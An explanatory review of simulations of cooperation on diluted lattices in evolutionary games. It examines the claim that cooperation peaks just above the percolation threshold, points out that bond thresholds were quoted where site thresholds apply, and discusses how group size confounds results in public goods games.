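# The best density of players for cooperation on networks, in two-player dilemmas and public goods games

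## What is being measured when cooperation is said to peak at a density?

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when individuals copy those who do better, or when those who do better leave more offspring. One of its oldest problems is cooperation, meaning help that leaves the helper worse off. When individuals meet at random, those who accept help and give none do better than the helpers, and helping dies out. Researchers have known since the early 1990s that the outcome can change when each individual deals only with a few fixed neighbours, and many studies have since used computer simulations of players on a grid or other network.

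Most of these simulations fill every point of the network. In a smaller group of studies, researchers leave some points empty to find the density at which cooperation does best. Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) gave the best-known answer in *Percolation threshold determines the optimal population density for public cooperation*, for games played in groups. They put the best density just above the percolation threshold, the density at which the occupied points first join into one cluster that runs across the whole network. They extended the claim to two-player games in *If players are sparse social dilemmas are too* (2012). Judging the claim requires knowing what the simulations count, because "best density" can mean at least three different things.

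### The games

In a two-player dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators each earn R, the reward, and two defectors each earn P, the punishment. When the choices differ, the defector earns T, the temptation, and the cooperator earns S, the sucker's payoff. The ranking of these four numbers determines which game they are playing.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Usual values, with R = 1 and P = 0 |
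|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | defect | defect | T = b, S = 0 |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | defect | cooperate | T = 1 + cost ratio, S = 1 − cost ratio |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | cooperate | defect | T = cost ratio, S = −cost ratio |

The prisoner's dilemma is the harshest of the three games because a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a drift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so each does best by doing whatever the other does.

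The usual payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma don't quite meet its strict definition, which requires P to be greater than S. Both are set to 0, so a player who faces a defector gets nothing either way. Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, call this version the weak prisoner's dilemma and let the temptation, b, run from 1 to 2. Setting both payoffs to 0 leaves only b to vary, and it seems harmless, since according to *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* (2023), the conclusions stay the same when P is a tiny positive number, which meets the strict definition.

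Larger groups need a different game. In the public goods game each of n group members either pays one unit into a common pool or pays nothing. The pool is then multiplied by the synergy factor r, and all members take an equal share whether they paid or not. With n_C contributors in the group, the payoffs (in the form that Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, give them, with the contribution set to 1) are

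contributor: r × n_C / n − 1

non-contributor: r × n_C / n

A player who contributes one unit gets back only r/n of it. So if r lies between 1 and n, each member gains by not contributing, although the group earns most when everyone contributes.

On a network, each player forms a group with all of its neighbours. On a square lattice, a grid where everyone has four neighbours, each group has G = 5 members, and each player belongs to five groups: its own and one around each neighbour. In the standard set-up, described in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013), a player's income is the sum of its payoffs from all its groups. *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2009) stresses that these overlapping memberships connect players who are not neighbours.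 On a full square lattice, a player's income depends on the choices of twelve others, eight of them two steps away.

### A lattice with vacancies

To vary the density, the simulators take a lattice of L × L places, put players on a randomly chosen share ρ of them and leave the rest vacant for the whole run. Each player starts as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. Only players on adjacent places are neighbours. The computer then runs the game until the mix of strategies settles, and the cooperation level is

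f_C = number of cooperators / (ρ × L²)

The denominator of that fraction is the number of players, not places. A lattice of 200 × 200 places at ρ = 0.6 holds 24,000 players. If 18,000 of them cooperate, f_C is 0.75, although cooperators occupy only 45 per cent of the places. In both of their papers, Wang, Szolnoki and Perc used lattices with sides of 200 to 1,200 places and gave them between ten thousand and a million rounds to settle. Size matters because cooperators can die out by chance alone on a small lattice.

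Vacancies also change the public goods game itself. A group of five with two empty places is a group of three, but papers usually report the synergy factor as r/G with G fixed at its full value of 5. If r/G = 0.8, then r = 4, and a contributor in a full group recovers 0.8 of each unit contributed. In a group of four the contributor recovers exactly 1, and in a group of three 1.33, so even a self-interested player would contribute in a group of three. A non-contributor in the same group still finishes one unit ahead of the contributors, and imitation depends on relative payoffs. Even so, thinning out the lattice makes the dilemma milder at the same time as it reduces contacts.

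### How strategies spread

Players in these models do not reason about the game. They imitate. The computer draws a player x at random, then draws one of x's neighbours, y, and works out what each of them earns from its present surroundings. Player y then takes over the strategy of x with probability

w = 1 / (1 + exp[(u_y − u_x) / (kK)])

where u_x and u_y are the two incomes, k is the number of neighbours on a full lattice and K is the noise. This is the Fermi rule, which borrows its S-shaped curve from statistical physics. Equal earners copy each other half the time. As K shrinks towards zero, y copies x only if x earns more; at any K above zero, y sometimes copies a player who earns less. For two-player games Wang and colleagues set K = 0.1, which makes kK equal to 0.4 on the square lattice. A lead of one unit then gives x a 92 per cent chance of passing on its strategy, and a deficit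 of one unit leaves it 8 per cent.

Values of K cannot be compared directly across papers. Wang and colleagues use K = 0.5 in their public goods paper and do not multiply it by k, while Perc and colleagues multiply K by the group size. Some studies use other updating rules, and the shape of the density curve depends on the rule.

One round consists of as many draws as there are players, so each gets one chance on average to pass on its strategy. Here is an invented patch of nine places, two of them vacant (shown as dots), treated as if nothing lay beyond its edges:

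```
C  C  D
C  C  ·
·  D  D
```

Suppose the players play the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.2. Each of the four cooperators has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2. The defectors at top right and bottom middle each have one cooperating neighbour and earn 1.2. The defector in the corner has only another defector as a neighbour and earns 0. Four of the seven players cooperate, so f_C starts at 0.57.

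Suppose the first draw picks the centre cooperator as x and the defector below it as y. Their incomes are 2 and 1.2, so the defector switches with probability w = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8/0.4)) = 0.88. Suppose it does. The new cooperator at bottom middle has one cooperating neighbour, the centre, and earns 1, while the corner defector can now exploit it and earns 1.2. The second draw picks the corner defector as x and bottom middle as y. The chance of conversion is 0.62, but it fails. The third draw picks the same pair with the roles reversed. The cooperator earns less than the defector, so its chance of converting it is only 0.38. Noise still allows the switch, and here it happens. If the other four draws all pair cooperators with cooperators, the round ends with six cooperators among seven players and f_C at 0.86.

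The vacancy on the right matters because it limits what the defector at top right can earn. If a cooperator filled it in the starting position, that defector would have two cooperators to exploit and would earn 2.4, against the 2 of the cooperator next to it. Its chance of converting that neighbour, if drawn, would rise from 0.12 to 0.73.

The same starting patch can also be used for a public goods game with r = 4 and one group centred on each player. The centre cooperator belongs to four groups and receives payoffs of 2, 2, 3 and 0.33, for a total of 7.33. The defector below it belongs to three groups and receives 1.33, 3 and 0, for a total of 4.33. With K = 0.5, the cooperator's chance of converting the defector is above 99 per cent.

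### Why neighbours help cooperators at all

Cooperators on the patch earned well because they were next to each other. Theorists call this effect spatial reciprocity. On a network, cooperators in compact clusters mostly meet one another, and only those on the boundary meet defectors. Martin Nowak and Robert May demonstrated the effect on a full lattice in 1992.

*Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) includes a case on Nowak and May's lattice, where each player has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and copies the highest earner it can see. Defectors cannot invade a rectangular block of cooperators at least three places wide and three long when T lies between 5/3 and 8/3 (with R = 1 and S = P = 0). In a three-by-three block, the middle cooperator earns 8. A defector next to the block touches at most three cooperators, so it earns at most 3T, which is less than 8 when T is below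 8/3. Every cooperator on the rim can see the middle one and copies it, so it keeps cooperating. The block does not grow either, because the best-paid cooperator on the rim earns 5, and above T = 5/3 the defectors facing it see other defectors earning more than that.

That guarantee applies to a deterministic rule on a full lattice. Under the Fermi rule, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster can always switch by chance, so clusters survive only if they regain cooperators about as fast as they lose them. Vacancies can help a cluster, since an empty site next to it holds no defector, but vacancies inside it leave its members with fewer cooperators to play with.

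### Percolation

Whether large clusters can form depends on how the occupied places connect, which is the subject of percolation theory. *Percolation on complex networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the theory with two examples. In a forest where a burning tree ignites only the trees next to it, a fire stays small if the trees are sparse but can spread to almost all of them once they are dense enough. This is site percolation, in which places are occupied or empty. In a porous stone under water, the core gets wet only if enough of the passages between neighbouring pores are open. This is bond percolation, in which every place is present and the links between them are open or closed.

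Either way there is a critical share, the percolation threshold. Below it every cluster is finite, however large the lattice. Above it a single cluster takes in a definite fraction of all places. The change is sharp only on an infinitely large lattice; on the finite ones that computers handle, a spanning cluster sometimes appears a little early or a little late. Li and colleagues collect the best estimates, here rounded to four decimals:

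| Lattice | Neighbours | Site threshold | Bond threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 3 | 0.6970 | 0.6527 |
| Square | 4 | 0.5927 | 0.5 (exact) |
| Triangular | 6 | 0.5 (exact) | 0.3473 |
| Simple cubic | 6 | 0.3116 | 0.2488 |

More neighbours generally mean a lower threshold, though the triangular and cubic lattices both have six neighbours and quite different thresholds. The two columns are not interchangeable, because emptying a place removes all of its links at once and leaves the surviving links bunched together around the remaining players. On a square lattice with 59.3 per cent of its places occupied, only about 35 per cent of the original links have a player at both ends. If the links had been cut at random instead, 35 per cent would be far too few to span the lattice.

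The distinction between site and bond thresholds has already caused some confusion. In their two-player paper, Wang and colleagues leave sites empty, so the site thresholds apply, but they quote bond thresholds: 0.5 for the square lattice, 0.6527 for the honeycomb, 0.3472 for the triangular and 0.2488 for the cubic. The matching site values are 0.04 to 0.15 higher. In the public goods paper they use site values, 0.59 and 0.5. A statement that cooperation peaks "slightly above the threshold" therefore has to be checked against the site column.

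Percolation is a property of the whole lattice, whereas a player's neighbourhood is only the four adjacent places. Each of these is occupied with probability ρ, so a player has 4ρ neighbours on average and none with probability (1 − ρ)⁴.

| Density ρ | Average number of neighbours | Share of players with none | Share with all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.0001 |
| 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
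| 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 3.8 | below 0.0001 | 0.81 |

A player with no neighbours has nobody to copy, so it keeps its starting strategy. Since half the players start as cooperators, f_C approaches 0.5 as the lattice empties, in any game and at any temptation to defect. At ρ = 0.1, isolated cooperators alone contribute 0.33 to f_C, although they have no one to cooperate with. By ρ = 0.59 their contribution has dropped to about 0.01, so a high cooperation level near the threshold reflects interactions between neighbours.

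### Three meanings of "best density"

In the density studies, the peak nearly always means the density at which f_C, the share of players who cooperate, is highest. When the dilemma is mild, this may not single out one density, because everybody ends up cooperating across a range of densities. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for the density at which cooperators can take over with the smallest synergy factor.

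The number of cooperators per place, ρ × f_C, measures how much cooperation a given area supports, and the average payoff measures how well off the players are. These quantities and the cooperation level, f_C, need not peak at the same density. In an invented example, a sparse population with a cooperation level of 0.95 at ρ = 0.62 has about 0.59 cooperators per place, while a crowded one with a cooperation level of 0.70 at ρ = 0.95 has about 0.67.

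| Measure (invented figures) | ρ = 0.62, f_C = 0.95 | ρ = 0.95, f_C = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators per player | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Cooperators per place | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Average payoff, weak prisoner's dilemma, b just above 1 | about 2.4 | about 2.7 |
| Average payoff, public goods game, r = 4, summed over groups | about 9.9 | about 10.1 |
| Average payoff, public goods game, r = 4, averaged over groups | about 2.9 | about 2.1 |

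The sparse population has a much larger share of players who cooperate but fewer cooperators per place. The payoff rows follow from the fact that all payoffs in the weak prisoner's dilemma come from cooperators. Each cooperator gives 1 to every cooperating neighbour and b to every defecting one. If cooperators have the average number of neighbours, 4ρ, then the average payoff per player is 4ρ × f_C, times a factor between 1 and b. That is roughly four times the number of cooperators per place. So when b is close to 1, the average payoff and the number of cooperators per place should peak at nearly the same density, which may well be higher than the density at which f_C peaks.

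In the public goods game, each contribution creates r − 1 units of net wealth. A cooperator contributes once to each of its groups, and it belongs to 1 + 4ρ groups on average. Summing over groups gives an average payoff of about (r − 1)(1 + 4ρ)f_C, which is almost the same for the two invented populations. Wang and Su instead average a player's income over its groups, which removes the factor 1 + 4ρ and gives the sparse population a clearly higher payoff. The density that makes players richest therefore depends partly on whether income is summed or averaged over groups.

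Models of incentives, though not of density, provide evidence that a policy chosen to promote cooperation may not maximise welfare. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, modelled an institution that pays to reward cooperators or punish defectors in a population without spatial structure. With an inefficient reward scheme, total payoff net of costs was highest when only about half the players cooperated, even though stronger rewards could have made all of them cooperate. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, tested reward schemes on a full square lattice of 10,000 players. The reward that maximised welfare was often not the cheapest one that secured a similar level of cooperation. In both models, cooperation and welfare differ because incentives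 cost money. The density models have no such expense, so any difference there would have to come from the number of partners each player has.

Wang and colleagues nonetheless present their result as a law linking population density with "social prosperity". They plot f_C against density, and a peak in f_C does not show at what density a population earns the most.

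## At what density does cooperation peak in two-player games?

Wang and colleagues made the two-player version of the percolation claim in *Scientific Reports* in 2012, based on simulations. They call the percolation threshold a "universal indicator" of the density at which cooperation does best, whatever the game or lattice. The evidence is best for the prisoner's dilemma on the square lattice, where cooperation peaks at a density of about 0.6 when the temptation to defect is almost strong enough to wipe out cooperators, and at higher densities when the temptation is weaker.

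### One model on four lattices

Wang and colleagues ran the prisoner's dilemma on four lattices, and the snowdrift and stag hunt games only on the square lattice. In every run, vacancies were placed at random and stayed fixed, strategies started in an even mix, and players copied each other under the Fermi rule. They had first tried the imitate-the-best rule, but it often froze the lattice in a pattern that depended on where the cooperators started.

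| Lattice | Neighbours on a full lattice | Noise (kK) | Temptations (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 3 | 0.3 | 1.01, 1.03, 1.05, 1.07, 1.15 |
| Square | 4 | 0.4 | 1.01, 1.03, 1.05, 1.07, 1.09, 1.15 |
| Triangular | 6 | 0.6 | 1.05, 1.075, 1.10, 1.125, 1.25 |
| Cubic | 6 | 0.6 | 1.05, 1.10, 1.15, 1.25 |

Multiplying K = 0.1 by the number of neighbours on a full lattice keeps the noise at a tenth of what a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns, which is 3 on the honeycomb lattice and 6 on the triangular one. But the noise stays the same when places are empty. At ρ = 0.6, a player on the square lattice has 2.4 neighbours on average, so the noise of 0.4 is a sixth of what a cooperator earns from that many cooperating neighbours. Thinning the lattice therefore removes contacts and increases the noise in copying relative to income.

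Wang and colleagues' choice of noise could affect their results, because noise itself changes how well cooperators do. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, simulated the game on a full square lattice to find the temptation at which cooperators die out. Cooperators survived at the highest temptation when noise was about 0.32. With almost no noise, or a lot of it, they died out at temptations barely above 1. Wang and colleagues used a noise of 0.4, which is close to the value most favourable to cooperators.

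### The prisoner's dilemma

On all four lattices, f_C is 0.5 at the lowest densities, equal to the initial share of cooperators. As density rises and players gain one or two neighbours, f_C falls, at first by the same amount whatever the temptation.

Half of all isolated pairs of players begin with one cooperator, who earns 0, and one defector, who earns b, the temptation to defect. On the square lattice, the defector eventually converts the cooperator with probability 0.93 if b = 1.01 and 0.95 if b = 1.15. Pairs that start out alike stay as they are. Cooperators therefore end up making up 29 per cent of paired players if b = 1.01 and 28 per cent if b = 1.15, and would still make up 25 per cent if b = 2.

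Temptation matters more once defectors have several cooperators to exploit. Raising b from 1.01 to 1.15 adds 0.14 to a defector's income if it has one cooperating neighbour and 0.56 if it has four. So the curves for different values of b separate as the lattice fills. At the lower temptations f_C climbs again, peaks at an intermediate density and then declines, while at the highest temptations it keeps falling.

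Wang and colleagues write that f_C is always highest at an intermediate density. This contradicts their description of high temptations, where f_C only falls as density rises and is therefore highest on a nearly empty lattice. Because f_C is 0.5 on a nearly empty lattice, a peak near the percolation threshold is the highest point of the whole curve only if it rises above 0.5.

Cooperation peaks at the highest densities on the honeycomb lattice and at the lowest on the cubic lattice, in line with their percolation thresholds. The cubic and triangular lattices make the most useful comparison because both have six neighbours per player, and Wang and colleagues tested both with a noise of 0.6 and temptations of 1.05, 1.10 and 1.25. If the best density depended only on the average number of neighbours, the two lattices would peak at the same density. The cubic lattice peaks at a lower density,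 so the way the neighbours are connected must matter too.

Besides percolation, the lattices differ in how a player's neighbours are connected. On a triangular lattice many of them are also neighbours of each other, which never happens on a cubic lattice. In preliminary runs on full lattices with very little noise, Szabó and colleagues found that cooperators survived on the triangular lattice, where overlapping triangles span the whole network, but died out on the cubic and honeycomb lattices, which have no triangles. A noise of 0.6 is much higher, but triangles could still explain part of the difference between the two peaks.

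### The snowdrift and stag hunt games

For the snowdrift game, Wang and colleagues tried cost ratios of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. Some cooperation survives in this game even without a network. In a large, randomly mixing population where a share x cooperates and the cost ratio is c, a cooperator earns x + (1 − x)(1 − c) per encounter on average, and a defector earns x(1 + c). These are equal when x = 1 − c, so 70 per cent of the players would cooperate at the lowest of the four ratios and 20 per cent at the highest. On the diluted square lattice, f_C again peaks at an intermediate density. Wang and colleagues describe the result as qualitatively identical to the one for the prisoner's dilemma.

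The stag hunt turned out differently. Here the cost ratios were 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Against neighbours who cooperate half the time, as they do at the start of a run, a cooperator earns (1 − c)/2 per neighbour and a defector earns c/2. Cooperation is therefore the better bet when c is below 0.5 and the worse one when c is above it. Wang and colleagues report that once the density exceeds the percolation threshold, the population goes over to full cooperation, and no peak appears. (Near the threshold "full" is a slight exaggeration. At ρ = 0.6 about 1 per cent of the players are defectors who have no neighbours and so never change.)

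If all players in the stag hunt cooperate at every density above the threshold, a crowded lattice has the same cooperation level as a sparser one above the threshold, and more cooperators per place. The threshold is then the minimum density needed for cooperation, not the best density for it.

### Thresholds from the wrong list

Wang and colleagues report that cooperation peaks at a density slightly above the percolation threshold, but they quote bond thresholds, and the correct ones for their model are site thresholds. For the square lattice, they give 0.5 instead of 0.59.

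Their figure for the honeycomb lattice, 0.6527, is the site threshold of the kagome lattice, a net of triangles and hexagons (Tarasevich and van der Marck, 1999, *An investigation of site-bond percolation on many lattices*). Treating each link of a honeycomb as a site, and joining any two links that share an end, produces a kagome lattice. The figure is therefore the threshold for a honeycomb with missing links, not missing players.

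Wang and colleagues seem to have used bond values by mistake, since they use site values in their public goods paper and cite the same percolation textbook in both papers. They do not seem to have corrected it. A preprint of the two-player paper dated 11 May 2012, more than three weeks after publication, still has the bond values, and the article's entry in Hong Kong Baptist University's research catalogue lists no correction.

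The error doesn't change the ranking of the lattices, because their site and bond thresholds come in the same order: cubic, triangular, square, honeycomb. It is harder to tell how closely the peaks match the thresholds, because Wang and colleagues published the curves without stating the density of any peak, and "a bit higher" than the wrong threshold is ambiguous. On the square lattice, a peak at 0.55 would be a bit above the paper's threshold of 0.5, but no cluster spans the lattice at that density. A peak at 0.62 would be 0.12 above the paper's threshold but only 0.03 above the correct one, so correcting the threshold would improve the match.

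The lattice changes drastically between the two thresholds. Leivas, Fernandes and Vainstein (2024), in *Anomalous behavior of Replicator dynamics for the Prisoner's Dilemma on diluted lattices*, measured the share of players in the largest cluster on a square lattice. It was 0.5 per cent at a density of 0.53, which is already above the bond threshold, and 92 per cent at 0.62.

### The peak moves with the temptation

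Leivas and colleagues also compared the peak with the correct threshold at a series of temptation values. They simulated the prisoner's dilemma under the Fermi rule on a square lattice of 512 × 512 places and averaged the results over ten samples. All players in their model update at the same moment, whereas those in the 2012 model of Wang and colleagues update one at a time. The noise is also a quarter of the earlier value on this lattice, because Leivas and colleagues use K = 0.1 without multiplying it by the number of neighbours.

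With so little noise, small differences in income have a larger effect on whether a player switches strategy. If a neighbouring cooperator and defector each earn their income from two cooperators, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector 2b. When the cooperator compares itself with the defector, it switches with probability 0.65 at b = 1.03 and 0.80 at b = 1.07. At Wang and colleagues' noise level, the probabilities would be 0.54 and 0.59. This is why a change of a few hundredths in b can decide whether cooperation survives.

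Leivas and colleagues found that for temptations (b) between 1.01 and 1.05, cooperation peaked at densities above the site threshold of 0.59, and the peak moved down towards the threshold as b rose. Above b = 1.05, cooperation began to disappear as soon as the density passed the threshold, and the peak was close to 0.59. At a density of 0.75, for example, about 60 per cent of players cooperated when b was 1.03, but defectors quickly took over the lattice when b was 1.07.

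The paper's explanation is that links added beyond the threshold can help either cooperators or defectors. When the temptation to defect is mild, the added links keep helping cooperators until the defectors around each cooperative cluster are numerous enough to break it up. When the temptation is strong, the added links help defectors immediately.

The close match at strong temptation is therefore less surprising than it may seem, because the peak cannot lie much above 0.6 if b is high enough to destroy cooperation at every density much above 0.6. That still leaves percolation to explain why cooperation rises as the density approaches the threshold, and why it collapses just beyond the threshold rather than at some other density.

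In the caption to their prisoner's dilemma curves, Wang and colleagues limit the match between the best density and the threshold to cases where b is close to the value at which cooperators would normally die out. Their abstract uses the word "universal" and omits this condition. They also don't give the value or say whether "normally" refers to a full lattice. No single value would hold in every case, because Szabó and colleagues' results show that the temptation cooperators can withstand changes with both the noise and the lattice. Leivas and colleagues' figure of 1.05 is for a square lattice at a noise of 0.1 and should not be applied to the other three lattices.

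"Universal" is too strong for this evidence. Wang and colleagues show results under imitation for six of the twelve combinations of three games and four lattices, all with K = 0.1 and an even starting mix. One of the six, the stag hunt, has no peak. Leivas and colleagues compared the peak with the site threshold for one game on one lattice, though they did find that the peak persists there at a quarter of the original noise. For the honeycomb, triangular and cubic lattices, the order of the peaks fits percolation, but neither study gives the distance between the peak and the site threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice, the threshold is roughly the lowest density at which Leivas and colleagues found a peak, and predicting how far above it the peak will be also requires knowing the temptation.

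## At what density does cooperation peak in public goods games?

In their public goods paper in *Physical Review E*, Wang and colleagues found that cooperation peaked at a density of about 0.62 on the square lattice and about 0.55 on the triangular lattice, slightly above the site percolation thresholds of 0.59 and 0.5. However, leaving sites empty shrinks the groups as well as removing connections, and no one seems to have measured how much each effect contributes to the peak.

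### The peaks on two lattices

On a full square lattice with noise K = 0.5, cooperators die out when r/G is below 0.75, and defectors die out when it is above 1.1. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review, gives almost the same limits, r = 3.74 and r = 5.49. Since r/G is a player's return on each unit they contribute to a full group, clustering lets cooperators survive while losing up to a quarter of each contribution, but they drive out defectors only when a contribution returns more to the contributor than they put in.

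As the lattice thins, cooperators need a lower synergy factor r both to survive and to take over. Below a density of about 0.6, the survival threshold keeps falling, but cooperators can no longer take over, even at very large r. A likely reason is that the lattice has broken into separate clusters. Defectors take over some of the small ones early in a run, and no cooperator can reach them afterwards.

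As in the prisoner's dilemma, the curves of f_C against density start at 0.5 and fall together until about ρ = 0.2, where they separate. At r/G = 0.6, f_C keeps falling as the lattice fills. At higher r/G, it rises to a peak near ρ = 0.62 and then declines, with the decline starting at a higher density when r is larger. The triangular lattice behaves similarly, although cooperators survive on a full triangular lattice down to r/G = 0.65.

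Wang and colleagues also tested the link to percolation by letting players copy anyone who belongs to one of their groups, including players two steps away. Strategies can then jump across some vacancies, so the lattice becomes connected at a lower density. The peak in cooperation also moved to a lower density, while the outcome on a full lattice hardly changed. The paper doesn't give values for the new threshold or the new peak, so the test supports the direction of the shift but not a close match between the two densities.

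The proposed explanation is that cooperators do best when neither vacancies nor defectors break up their clusters. Three snapshots of the square lattice at r/G = 0.8 illustrate this. At a density of 0.40, vacancies separate the cooperators, and at 0.95, defectors do. At 0.71, one cluster of cooperators spans the lattice. This density is 0.12 above the percolation threshold and 0.09 above the reported peak, so the snapshot does not show the lattice at either.

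### Smaller groups make contributing pay

In a two-player game, removing a neighbour removes one game and leaves the others unchanged. In a public goods game, it also shrinks the groups the neighbour would have joined, which raises the return on each contribution because r stays fixed.

A group centred on a player is full only if all four adjacent places are occupied, which at ρ = 0.62 has a probability of 0.62⁴, or 15 per cent. The probabilities of the other group sizes can be calculated in the same way.

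| Members in the group | Share of groups at ρ = 0.62 | Return to the giver per unit contributed, r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 36% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2% | 4.00, if a lone player's group pays out |

Contributing reduces a player's own income only in the full groups. Almost half of the groups have two or three members, and in those a player who cared only about its own income would contribute.

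A group of n members gives each of them a return of r/n per unit contributed, so their returns add up to r. There is one group per player, and each player belongs to 1 + 4ρ groups on average, so the average return per unit over all memberships is r / (1 + 4ρ).

| Density ρ | Average members per group | Share of groups that are full | Average return per unit, r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.80 |
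| 0.95 | 4.8 | 81% | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 4.2 | 41% | 0.95 |
| 0.71 | 3.8 | 25% | 1.04 |
| 0.62 | 3.5 | 15% | 1.15 |

On a full lattice, cooperators drive out defectors once the return passes 1.1. With r fixed at 4, thinning the lattice to a density of about 0.66 raises the average return from 0.80 to 1.1, and percolation plays no part in this increase. The comparison is rough because players on the thinner lattice also have fewer neighbours and groups, but it shows that group size could account for much of the rise in cooperation.

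The same effect makes the snapshots harder to interpret. At a density of 0.95, contributors lose an average of 17 per cent of what they give, whereas at 0.71 they gain 4 per cent. Defectors may break up the cooperative clusters on the denser lattice partly because the dilemma is harsher there.

It also complicates the wider-imitation test. Wang and colleagues report the peak in that test for r/G = 0.5, or r = 2.5, where the average return reaches 1 only when the density has dropped to 0.375. If cooperators needed small groups, we would therefore expect a peak at a low density, provided that strategies can still spread among such scattered players.

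These calculations assume that groups form only around players. Wang and colleagues do not state whether a group also forms around a vacancy, but two details suggest that it may. They add up each player's income over five groups, without making an exception for vacant centres. And letting players copy fellow group members could not lower the percolation threshold if every group had a player at its centre, because that player would already connect the members. If groups do form around vacancies, the average return at ρ = 0.62 is 1.28 instead of 1.15, which makes the dilemma even milder.

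Groups of one probably yield no payoff. If they did, then in an isolated pair of one cooperator and one defector with r = 4, the cooperator would earn 3 from each of the three vacancy-centred groups it had to itself, and 11 in total, against the defector's 4. Cooperation would then rise at low densities, but in the simulations it falls. Leaving out groups of one lowers the average return at ρ = 0.62 from 1.15 to 1.13, or from 1.28 to 1.22 if groups form around vacancies.

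### Why small groups do not rescue cooperators by themselves

These returns would be enough to make many players contribute if they chose whatever earned them the most. But players copy neighbours who earn more, and a defector always earns one unit more from a group than the cooperators in it.

Without the extra groups, the isolated cooperator and defector share two groups of two, one centred on each player. In each group, the cooperator contributes 1, which becomes 4, and both players receive 2. The defector earns 4 in total, and the cooperator earns 2 after subtracting its contributions. The defector would earn 6 if it also contributed. Instead, at K = 0.5, both players end up defecting in 98 per cent of cases and earn nothing from then on.

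A larger r would not help this cooperator, because it would add the same amount to both players' incomes. The defector would still lead by 2, the total of the cooperator's two contributions. This explains why the curves for different values of r coincide at low densities, where most players who have any neighbours are in very small clusters.

Any two neighbours on a square lattice share exactly two groups, and a defector earns 2 more than a cooperating neighbour from those groups. The cooperator can make up this difference only in its other groups. If the two players have equally cooperative partners in their other groups, and those groups have n members each, the cooperator gains r/n − 1 per group relative to the defector. With r = 4, that is a loss of 0.2 in groups of five, nothing in groups of four and a gain of 0.33 in groups of three. Each player has at most three such groups, so groups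 of three would make up only half of the difference.

Cooperators therefore still need other cooperators around them. In a group of only cooperators, each member earns r − 1, which is 3 when r = 4, whatever the group's size. One such group is enough for a cooperator to overcome the defector's lead if the defector earns nothing outside the groups the two share. Small groups reduce how much clustering cooperators need, but on a lattice with r = 4 they rarely remove the need for it. In a theory for weak selection, where income only slightly influences who copies whom, Wang and Su also attribute the advantage of public goods games on networks partly to the separation of groups.

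### How to separate group size from connections

A simple control would hold constant the return each player gets on a unit they contribute. A simulation could do this by multiplying contributions in a group of n members by n × r/G, where r/G is the return in a full group. With r/G = 0.8, the synergy factor would be 4 in a group of five, 3.2 in a group of four and 2.4 in a group of three. If cooperation still peaked near the percolation threshold, the milder dilemma in smaller groups could not be the cause. No study of a diluted lattice seems to have done this.

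In *Group-size dependent synergy in heterogeneous populations*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2022) used random networks of about 5,000 players with six neighbours each on average. No place was vacant, but group sizes varied because some players had more neighbours than others. When all groups had the same synergy factor, small groups became the most cooperative. Lee and colleagues then made the factor grow with group size, up to a limit of eleven members, and compared versions with the same average factor. Cooperation increased, and large groups became more cooperative than small ones. When the factor grew with the square of the number of other members, cooperators survived at almost half the average synergy they had needed before.

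In one version of this model, the synergy factor grew in proportion to the number of other members. This resembles the control because it nearly equalises the return per unit in groups of five or more. It led to more cooperation than a uniform factor, which shows that cooperators do not always depend on small groups having a better return. But in this model, a higher factor in large groups offset the lower factor in small ones. On a diluted lattice, nearly all groups shrink together, so the control would lower the factor almost everywhere without raising it elsewhere to compensate.

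Results from full lattices suggest that larger groups would hurt cooperators, though the studies seem to contradict each other. Hauert (2005), in *Public goods games*, states that larger groups need a larger multiplication factor, r, for cooperation to persist. Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, found that large groups helped cooperators. The results differ mostly because the studies hold different quantities constant. Szolnoki and Perc measured r relative to group size, G. To show defectors winning at about the same distance below the cooperators' survival limit, they used r/G = 0.74 for groups of 5 and 0.24 for groups of 301, which correspond to r = 3.7 and r = 72. Large groups therefore need a lower r/G but a much higher r.

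Dilution shrinks the groups while the multiplication factor r stays fixed, which helps cooperators by raising r/G, where G is the group size. A control would keep r/G fixed, and in that comparison cooperators do worse in smaller groups. On a full square lattice, Szolnoki and colleagues likewise found that cooperators needed a higher r/G to survive in groups of two than in groups of five, although they needed a slightly lower one to take over completely. Full lattices are an imperfect guide, because players in larger groups also belong to more groups.

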